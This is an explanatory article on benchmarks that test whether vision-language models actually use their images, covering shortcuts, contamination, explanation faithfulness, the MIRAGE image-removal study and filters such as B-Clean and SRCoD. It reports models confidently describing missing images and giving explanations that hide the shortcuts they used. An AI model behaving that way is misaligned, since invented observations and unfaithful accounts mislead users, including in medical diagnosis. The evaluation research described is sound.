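# Benchmarks that test why multimodal models give their answers

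## Why accuracy does not show how a multimodal model reached its answer

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input. The most common type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Many of the items come from visual question answering (VQA), a task in which the model answers a question about an image, often by choosing from a short list. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

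A model's accuracy does not show how it reached its answers. There are usually several ways to get the right answer to a question about a picture, and some of them don't use the picture. This doesn't affect the score when the test pictures are ordinary, but it matters when the model is given an unusual picture, such as an X-ray with a rare finding, for which the usual answer is wrong. Since about 2016, researchers have been building test items meant to show what a model based its answer on.

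### From picture to answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built one in which the parts are unusually easy to tell apart, because they trained only the connector. The encoder, with about 400 million parameters, turns each patch of the image into a vector, a list of numbers. The connector, or projector, has about 50 million parameters and maps each patch vector into the space where the language model represents its tokens (words and pieces of words). The language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters and had learned from text alone. It receives the projected patches and the question as one sequence. If x is the image, q the question and a the answer, the whole system is

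p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where E is the encoder, P the projector, emb the language model's ordinary way of turning words into vectors, and f the language model. The patches go in "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Developers more often train all three parts together, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes *A failure of Imagination* (2026) for the Qwen2.5-VL models, but there too the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token.

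Each layer of the language model uses attention, an operation in which every position in the sequence takes in a weighted mix of information from the positions before it. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which image tokens come before text tokens and the same layers process both. The vector that produces the model's answer combines information from the image patches, the question, and the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. The weights store general knowledge, such as the fact that dogs have four legs.

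A multimodal model's answer does not show whether it came from the image or the text. The model has no separate channel for visual evidence, and image and text tokens grow more alike as they pass through its layers. Lee and colleagues compared the directions of the average image vector and the average text vector, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.46 by the twelfth layer and 0.91 by the seventy-seventh. These averages leave out detail, and patches showing a dog could still be read as "dog", so the image's content survives.

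### Four routes to "four"

Suppose a VLM is given a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn and the multiple-choice question "How many legs does this dog have?" It can reach the right answer, four, in at least four ways.

**Looking.** The model's layers combine information from the image patches that show the legs to produce a count. The item's author intended this route. The resulting answer is grounded, meaning that it depends on the relevant evidence in the image.

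A model can answer correctly by relying on a prior, which is what it expects from its training before it uses the image. If the question is how many legs the dog in a picture has, the model can answer "four" from the words alone. If the question said "this animal" instead, the encoder would have to identify the dog, but the language model could still supply the number of legs. Replacing the dog with a hen would change the answer to two, so the answer would depend on the image even though the model never used the legs in the picture. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the wording and the options favour "gray" even without the image.

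A multimodal model can sometimes pick the right answer from the image and the answer options alone. Suppose the picture shows a dog and the options are "four legs", "two wheels", "six petals" and "a pair of wings". Only the first fits, so the model doesn't need the question. This is a shortcut, a feature that yields right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) tested several vision-language models on six benchmarks, giving them only the images or videos and the options. The models averaged 51.57%, against 61.11% with the question. When the researchers replaced the wrong options in one video benchmark with ones that suited the footage, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the question fell from 62.31% to 25.58%, where guessing gives 20%. This shows that the shortcut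 was available, but it is harder to say whether a model takes it when it also has the question.

Other shortcuts in the answer options work without the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume with a fixed layout.

A model can answer correctly by recalling the item, since the photograph, question and answer may all have been in its training data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, note that the standard medical test sets had been publicly downloadable for three to seven years. They found contamination, but some of the usual detection methods gave signals that did not hold up under controls. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) detects contamination by altering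 the item without making it harder. A model that has only memorised the original should tend to fail on the altered version.

Some of these routes are hard to separate even with a purpose-built test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and options and testing it on the rest, to expose patterns in the test set itself. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the text-only model learned little from this training, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice items correctly without the image. The paper concludes that GPT-4o drew on knowledge from its training. The result rules out learnable patterns in the options as the main explanation, but it does little to distinguish such knowledge from recall of memorised test items, because GPT-4o would have acquired both before the test.

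Zhang and colleagues had people label 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks by what a person needs to solve them: the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together. The dog question would count as solvable from the text alone. These labels don't show how a model reaches its answer. A model may find a shortcut on an item labeled as requiring both inputs, or it may count the dog's legs when it didn't need to. A photograph of a three-legged dog would help distinguish looking at the image from relying on the prior. With an ordinary photograph, all four routes get the same score.

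### Three meanings of "why"

Asking why a model answered "four" can mean asking whether a different image, wording or set of options would have changed its answer. A tester can find out by making the change and comparing the outputs, without access to the model's internals.

The question can also be about the model's explanation, meaning any reasons the model states for its answer, before or after giving it. The tester then wants to know whether those reasons actually led to the answer. Or the question can be about the computation itself, meaning which patches, layers and vectors produced the word "four". Answering this requires access to the network's internal activity.

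Comparing accuracy with and without an image can show that the image influenced a model's answers, but not how. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, accuracy on a task about comparing the reflectance of surfaces was 14.1 points lower with the image than without it. The image clearly made the answers worse, but this result does not show which visual feature was responsible or whether the model's stated reasons would have mentioned that feature.

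Written reasoning, the steps a model writes before or with its answer, may not show what caused the answer. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes direct answering as a black box and presents written steps as a way to make the process traceable. In its formula for text models, the answer depends only on the last written step. If real models worked that way, the steps would show what caused the answer. But a typical VLM still has the image and the question in its context when it writes the answer, and either can affect the answer without passing through the steps.

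### Faithful, true of the image, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, use "perceptual faithfulness" to mean whether an explanation's visual claims are true of the image. In one of their examples, a chain of reasoning fits the model's final answer but describes a bicycle as yellow, apparently because a yellow bus is nearby.

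The brown dog shows how these properties come apart. In each row below the answer is "four".

| What produced the answer | Explanation | Faithful? | Perceptually faithful? | Plausible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | "There are two front legs and two hind legs in the picture." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prior | "Dogs have four legs." | Yes | Makes no claim about the image | Fairly |
| Counting the legs | "I counted the legs of the black dog." | In the main | No, the dog is brown | Only to someone who has not seen the photograph |
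| Answer options | "Only one option fits a dog." | Yes | Yes | Not as a reason for a count |

Li and colleagues focus on perceptual faithfulness because a checker can compare each reasoning step with the image but cannot observe the model's decision process. They also hypothesise that reasoning that is faithful to the image tends to be faithful to the decision process too. The top row of the table gives a reason to doubt this. On ordinary pictures the prior and the image agree, so a model can describe the picture correctly and still answer from the prior.

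Human ratings of explanations do not show how a model reached its answer either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these ratings measure plausibility, since a person who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and so make better decisions, but the highlights would still misrepresent how the model reached its answers.

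Faithfulness tests therefore rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the methods of the time. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent, which justifies erasing the supposedly important part to see whether the answer changes. The dog item casts doubt on all three. Four models could give the same answer to it by reasoning in four different ways. Erasing the legs might not change the answer of a model that had counted them, because the model would then rely on its prior.

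Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be strictly faithful, and they called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Researchers have made little progress on the underlying difficulty since then. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes researchers assessing faithfulness through proxies, which can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

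### Early diagnostic benchmarks, 2016 to 2019

The first VQA tests built around these problems are now dated. They evaluated models that learned from a benchmark's own training set, and most of those models were far smaller than current VLMs. Later tests reuse ideas from these early designs.

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) named their benchmark, *CLEVR*, partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with about a million generated questions. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from a full description of the scene. Outside knowledge doesn't help, because a cube is no more likely to be red than any other colour. The designers also sampled questions so that each answer was about equally common within a question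 family. On questions about an object's colour, a network that received only the question scored about 12.5%, which is chance for eight colours.

Some shortcuts remained in CLEVR. The same question-only network reached 60% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists, possibly because questions with longer descriptions more often had the answer "no". Other questions had steps a model could skip. For example, a model could answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without understanding "behind" if every cube in the scene was brown. Models also learned new priors from the training scenes. When Johnson and colleagues swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and testing, the best model's accuracy on their colours fell from 85% to 51%. CLEVR also provided little evidence about how models handle photographs.

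VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors) uses real photographs and tests whether models rely on which answers were common in training. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) noted that models tended to answer "2" to "how many" questions whatever the object. They grouped existing questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" was tennis in training and skiing in the test. They argued that a model that answered for the "right reasons" should still do well. Every model they tried did much worse on the new split, and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge dropped from 59.71% on the ordinary split to 36.33%.

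Researchers knew how VQA-CP was split into training and test sets, which weakened it as a test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the inverse of those in training, and that most published methods exploited this, by design or by accident. Many also used the test set to tune their settings. A program that guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training, scored 83% on yes-or-no questions without using the image's content, better than any published method. VQA-CP also controlled for only one kind of bias, the link between a question's opening words and its answer.

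Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, objected that VQA-CP may unfairly punish educated guesses, which are a legitimate strategy when information is lacking. They preferred to make guessing less effective. They generated 22 million questions from detailed annotations of 113,000 photographs, then cut these to 1.7 million with more evenly distributed answers. They also added metrics other than accuracy, two of which concern the reasons for an answer.

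Consistency takes the questions a model got right and asks others whose answers follow from them. A model that has called an apple red should not go on to call it green. People scored 98.4% and the best model 81.6%. But a network that received no image at all scored 68.7%, so a good part of consistency was available from text alone. Grounding measured how much of a model's attention fell on the image region relevant to the question, and the best model scored 82%. Only models with a suitable attention mechanism could get this score. It also fell to 43% when the researchers fed models a coarser grid of image features in place of detected objects, which suggests that it partly measured the format of the input. Attention on the dog's legs would in any case leave open whether the legs decided the answer. (GQA has a "plausibility" score too, but it checks whether an answer is reasonable for the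 object in question, such as red for an apple, and has nothing to do with convincing explanations.)

None of the three benchmarks had to deal with models trained on much of the public web. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, observe that the diagnostics of this period addressed shortcuts but not leakage from web-scale training. VQA-CP's control in particular requires the tester to choose the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues note that companies now train VLMs privately, so outsiders cannot guarantee any difference between training and test data. Testers can still control each item's image, question and options, and any reasoning text the model is made to continue from.

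## Taking the image away: the MIRAGE study

The simplest way to check whether a test item needs its image is to leave the image out. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University did this with leading models of the time. They reported in *Mirage* that the models usually answered as though an image were there and kept most of their accuracy on standard benchmarks. Developers cite the same benchmarks as evidence of visual ability. For example, Google's post *Gemini 3 Pro*, which presents that model's vision skills, names five of the six benchmarks that the Stanford group used.

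### Questions about images that don't exist

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. Asadi and colleagues sent each question without an image and gave no hint that one was missing. One question is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray", and a good response would point out that there is no X-ray.

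The MIRAGE study defines a mirage as a response in which a model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt. GPT-5 served as the judge model, checking whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. Averaged over the categories, the rate was above 60% for all the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

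The invented details were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

Mirage rates depend a lot on the wording around the question. When the researchers added an instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but a line stating that there was one attachment brought them back. In the study's medical experiment, the researchers used a similar line, falsely telling Gemini-3-Pro that it had an image. They asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and the answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks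 and melanoma.

The judge may also have counted too many mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same judging template with a smaller judge model and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses. The smaller judge caught 96% of the responses that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. Many of those responses were to wrong images instead of missing ones, so the error on Phantom-0 could be smaller.

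Testers usually can't tell whether a visual reason in an explanation produced the answer, but they can rule it out if the model had no image. Asadi and colleagues report that models without images often left out the shortcuts they had used and described an image that would justify the chosen option. These descriptions looked much like descriptions of real images, so readers could not use plausibility to identify the unfaithful ones.

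### The mirage score

Phantom-0 has no right answers to score. To see how much accuracy survives without images, Asadi and colleagues turned to existing benchmarks and defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The MIRAGE study measured how much of their accuracy GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept when the images were removed from six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (college-level questions), Video-MMMU and Video-MME (video), VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). The prompts were unchanged, so they still included the instruction to answer from the image, and most required the model to choose an option. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The average share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

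MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions in the four-option version used here. GPT-5.1 got 829 of them (47.9%) right without images and 76.0% right with images, which gives a mirage score of about 0.63. This is high for a benchmark whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

A model that guessed at random would get 25% of four-option questions right, so the score includes lucky guesses in the accuracy kept without the image. Subtracting chance from both figures gives (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25), or about 0.45. Asadi and colleagues do not make this correction. The last two columns of the table apply the same arithmetic to all the counts they published, using 20% as chance for the two five-option benchmarks.

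| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
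| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The corrected scores are still well above zero, so the models did get a lot from the text. They don't support the paper's most quoted claim, though, which is that every model scored more without images on every benchmark than the images then added. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, the text was worth 22.9 points above chance and the images another 28.1. For Gemini-3-Pro the claim fails even without the correction. Images added 39.9 points to its 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 points to its 32.1% on MicroVQA. (The chart behind the claim may come from different runs.)

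Random guessing may also help explain why the medical benchmarks did worst. The VQA-RAD questions in the study were all yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 0.71.

The MMMU-Pro scores may have a further problem, because the with-image figures of 76.0%, 68.0% and 81.0% are identical to those that Google DeepMind published for the same three models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), a method note for a related model, reports MMMU-Pro scores averaged over two harder versions of the test, one with ten options and one called "Vision". If the Stanford group took its with-image scores from the published table, it divided accuracy without images on an easier test by accuracy with images on a harder one. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), an independent leaderboard,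 used the four-option version and measured 83.18% for GPT-5.1. Using that figure lowers the mirage score to about 0.58, or 0.39 after correcting for chance. Vals used its own prompt and settings, so these results are rough.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers already had a way to look for questions that can be answered without their image. They removed the image, told a model that it was gone and asked for a guess. MicroVQA used a similar method to find language shortcuts.

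Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with silently leaving the image out ("mirage mode"), using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The guess-mode prompt added only a statement that the image had been removed and an instruction to "take your best guess based on your knowledge" and give a reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher in mirage mode on 23, higher in guess mode on five, and the same on two. If the two modes were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

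So designers who filter with guess mode will probably miss some questions that a model can answer without the image. The reason accuracy drops in guess mode is less clear. Asadi and colleagues suggest, as an inference, that the model operates cautiously in guess mode but also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark in mirage mode. The comparison covers only one model and one wording, and the passage added for guess mode contradicts the earlier instruction to answer from the image, which could itself lower accuracy.

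A separate experiment does suggest that models have learned something about particular benchmarks. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The name gives no information about the missing image, but it could help the model recall items from training, or just the kind of answer that benchmark tends to have.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

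To test how well a model can do using only such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained one that could not accept images. They chose ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays, and started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that was released some nine months before the benchmark. They trained the model on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, with the images removed, and then tested it on questions that ReXVQA's designers had kept private.

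The text-only model beat every frontier model in the comparison and outperformed the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to the reference ones, and some were indistinguishable from them.

The comparison was uneven because the radiologists and the frontier models had not studied 100,000 ReXVQA questions first. The result shows that the benchmark's questions and options contain enough regularity to predict the answer very often. The private test set has the same regularity, so keeping it secret didn't help. Not all benchmarks have this problem. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* found that similar training on MMMU taught a text-only model little.

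### Whether the image goes unused when it is there

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a model that expects dogs to have four legs may still count the legs. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They also did not look for the mechanism inside the models. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats comparing answers with and without the image as only a proxy for what happened when the image was present.

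To show that a system doesn't use an image, a tester has to supply images and change them. *NepOOC-M* (2026) does this with a benchmark for detecting captions that put a photograph in a false context. The tested system, a small classifier that combines an image network with a text network, did no better than text alone. *NepOOC-M* then swapped the photographs between items, and separately replaced them with black images. At most one of 228 predictions changed, so the predictions hardly depended on which image the system received.

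Images can also affect a model's answers when the text is enough. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests whether a model can work out why an AI agent failed at a task, given a record of text and screenshots. In 125 of the records, the text alone contained the necessary evidence. Removing the images from these records raised accuracy at naming the stage of the failure from 52.8% to 63.2%, but lowered accuracy at naming its mechanism from 29.6% to 24.8%. An image-removal filter would class these items as not needing their images, despite these effects.

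Ahmed and colleagues also tested each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. For these tests they used a judge that also read a caption of the image shown. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 73.9% of the black images, 37.5% of the wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of those from a different domain. A model that ignored its images would have had roughly the same rate for all three, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B evidently detected many of the mismatches.

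They also explain why ordinary training does so little to discourage answering without looking. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. Training reduces a loss, a number that is lower when the model gives more probability to the right answers. Then

(lowest loss without using V) − (lowest loss using V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. For the dog question it is close to zero, because nearly every photographed dog has four legs. A model that ignored the image on such questions would therefore do almost as well as one that used it. This result holds for ideal models with unlimited data, and does not show how often a trained VLM ignores the image.

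The second part of their explanation is that training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained ten open models to decline when the image was black or wrong. Mirage rates, which had ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%, fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with the right image stayed close to its original 47.0%, but the model declined an average of 14.8% of questions that had the right image, up from 2.6%.

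This kind of training would make the mirage score hard to interpret, because a low score does not prove that a model uses the image. A model that declined to answer whenever the image was missing would score near zero, even if it answered from its prior whenever an image was present.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to make existing benchmarks fairer tests of vision. It has four steps:

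1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions each one gets right.
2. Delete every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

The MIRAGE study applied the procedure to three benchmarks with three models, skipping the optional step. This removed about three quarters of the questions. The table shows accuracy with images, in percent, before and after the removal.

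| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Luck could account for much of the share of questions deleted, so that share may overstate how compromised the benchmarks were. The paper does not estimate the effect of luck, and the following calculations are not in it. Three models guessing independently among four options would all miss a given question with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, so the filter would delete about 58% of questions by luck alone. It actually deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro. With five options, luck alone would delete 49%, compared with actual figures of 74% and 77%. Using more models makes the problem worse.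 Ten models guessing at random would delete 94% of a four-option benchmark, including many questions that do need the image.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) makes a similar correction to a different count. On 303 of 1,500 questions (20.2%), a group of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. The paper estimates that such ties would occur on 17.0% of questions even if the answers given without images had nothing to do with the questions. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points suggest that the image added nothing.

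The questions that survive B-Clean are unusual too. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, where guessing gives 20%, though it must have scored about 75% on the 802 questions that the filter deleted. The low score could be chance, since it means 37 right out of 240 instead of the expected 48, and a guesser would do that badly roughly one time in twenty. The filter could also explain it. B-Clean deletes a question if any model's prior points to the right option, which leaves a surplus of questions on which the priors point to a wrong one. A model that still relies on its prior when it has the image will then do worse than a guesser.

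Like a photograph of a three-legged dog, questions with misleading priors are good for testing whether a model looks at the image, but they give a poor estimate of how well it sees in general. The filter also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, since models will miss those with or without the image. A score of 15.4% could reflect any mix of misleading priors, wrong answer keys and very hard questions.

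Asadi and colleagues give some of these warnings themselves. They say that B-Clean may leave compromised questions in, that its scores are not absolute, and that the scores can't be compared with those of a model that took no part in the filtering. But they treat the ranking changes on two of the three benchmarks as important. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, and the gaps between them are small enough that they could easily be noise. The two models are 1.1 points apart on the filtered MMMU-Pro, which is about five questions out of 428, and about ten questions out of 514 apart on MedXpertQA-MM.

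Some of the "before" scores for MMMU-Pro may also be too low, if they come from the harder versions of the test. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score appears unaffected by the filter, going from 68.0% to 68.2%. But Vals AI measured 81.34% for a version of that model on the four-option test. If that were the "before" score, the filter would have lowered the score by about 13 points.

### Image removal on newer models

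Nobody seems to have published Phantom-0 rates or mirage scores for the leading models of late 2026. With images, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon score 89% on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro* leaderboard, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Without matching text-only runs, there is no way to tell how much of that 89% depends on the images.

Other tests from the second half of 2026 show that the effect persists, though its strength varies. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tests models that take text, images and sound. With only the text, they scored 9 to 23 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and 16 on average. With all the inputs, they scored about 45 to 55 points above chance. Text alone accounted for about a third of the models' above-chance score, somewhat less than GPT-5.1's corrected 0.45 on MMMU-Pro.

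Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, accessed through their developers' interfaces, on questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. At least one model answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. That figure includes some lucky guesses because, as in B-Clean, a question counts if any model gets it right. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one domain and 77.3 in another. With differences that large, a model's average mirage score will depend heavily on which benchmarks it includes.

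### Diagnosing single items with SRCoD

B-Clean treats one correct answer without the image as proof that a question is compromised. A less drastic approach is to estimate how much the image and the text each contribute for each question. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called structure-response co-calibrated diagnosis (SRCoD). To check it, they collected the human labels that sort questions by the inputs a person needs.

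They gave each question to 14 VLMs under four conditions: with the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The answer options were always there. They then fitted a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Let v be 1 if the model gets the image and 0 otherwise, and let t be the same for the question text. The chance of a correct answer is

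P(correct) = σ[(a₀θ₀ − b₀) + v(a₁θ₁ − b₁) + t(a₂θ₂ − b₂) + vt(a₃θ₃ − b₃)]

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each θ is an ability of the model: a base ability, one for images, one for text, and one for combining them. Each b is the item's difficulty in that respect, and each a is how strongly the item separates able models from less able ones. The last term counts only when the model has both inputs.

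From the fitted formula, Zhang and colleagues calculate how an average model would do under each condition. Invented numbers for the dog question show how this works. Say the chance of a correct answer is 0.25 with only the options, 0.40 with the image, 0.90 with the question and 0.95 with both. The item then gets four scores:

- Redundant (either input is enough): the lower of the two single-input chances minus the options-only chance, 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.
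- Visual-dominant: the image's chance minus the best without it, 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50.
- Textual-dominant: the question's chance minus the best without it, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.
- Synergistic (both inputs are needed): the chance with both minus the better single input, 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

A standard formula converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Textual-dominant has the highest share here, at 0.37, followed by redundant at 0.26. The shares form a graded profile, which one lucky answer from one model changes only slightly.

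SRCoD also uses a separate estimator that doesn't depend on whether the 14 models were right. It uses the item's image, text and correct answer to calculate how much information about the answer is in the image alone, in the text alone, in both, or only in their combination. SRCoD pulls the fitted profile towards this estimate, strongly when the estimate clearly favours one category and hardly at all when it is spread evenly. This is meant to keep the models' weaknesses from being mistaken for properties of the item. If the models can't read graphs, for example, their failures are weak evidence of whether a question needs its graph.

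On the 3,000 human-labelled items, SRCoD's category matched the human label 61.3% of the time. The best earlier method, which uses only the models' responses, matched 55.8% of the time, and comparing accuracy across the four conditions matched 41.5%. Guessing would match 25%. SRCoD is a clear improvement, but it still differs from the human labels too often to be relied on for any single question. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since people agreed only moderately on which items could be solved from one input.

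The categories can also be misleading. In one item, the question is which object has a green blanket on its back, and the options are bicycle, car, horse and building. People could answer from the text alone, because only the horse has a back that would carry a blanket. They could also answer from the image and options without the question, because the picture is full of horses. The item is labelled "redundant", though people could answer either way without finding the blanket.

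Zhang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and they warn that profiles still depend on the chosen models. For instance, a model's poor understanding of molecular diagrams can make an item look more synergistic than it is. Their prompts could have the same effect. The text-only prompt tells the model that no image is available, much like the guess mode that lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy in the Stanford study. If it also lowers other models' accuracy, SRCoD will underestimate how many questions they could answer when an image is missing and the prompt doesn't say so.

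## Changing one fact in the image: CounterCount

Leaving the image out shows whether a model can answer without it. To test whether a model uses an image it is given, researchers can change one fact in the image so that the correct answer changes, then ask the same question. They call the altered picture a counterfactual image. For example, if the image shows a dog with five legs, an answer of four suggests that the model relied on its prior knowledge of dogs instead of counting the legs.

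The result is easier to interpret if the tester also shows the model the unaltered picture. If the model answers "four" for both pictures, the fifth leg made no difference to its answer. If it answers "four" for the unaltered picture and "five" for the altered one, the second answer depended on the legs. The first answer may still have come from the prior, because a model could rely on the prior until something in a picture looks odd.

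### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and then add a leg. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked neutral counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often put a false claim in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the words or the picture had misled the model.

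The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On average, the five models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 9.52%, and the others each scored below 1%. All five scored 100% on a set of unaltered pictures. The full benchmark, VLMBias, also has altered logos, flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Average accuracy across the seven kinds of picture was 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge.

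The vision encoders' output contained enough information to count the legs, including the extra ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, reached 95.26% on leg counting using only that output. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the images, accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%.

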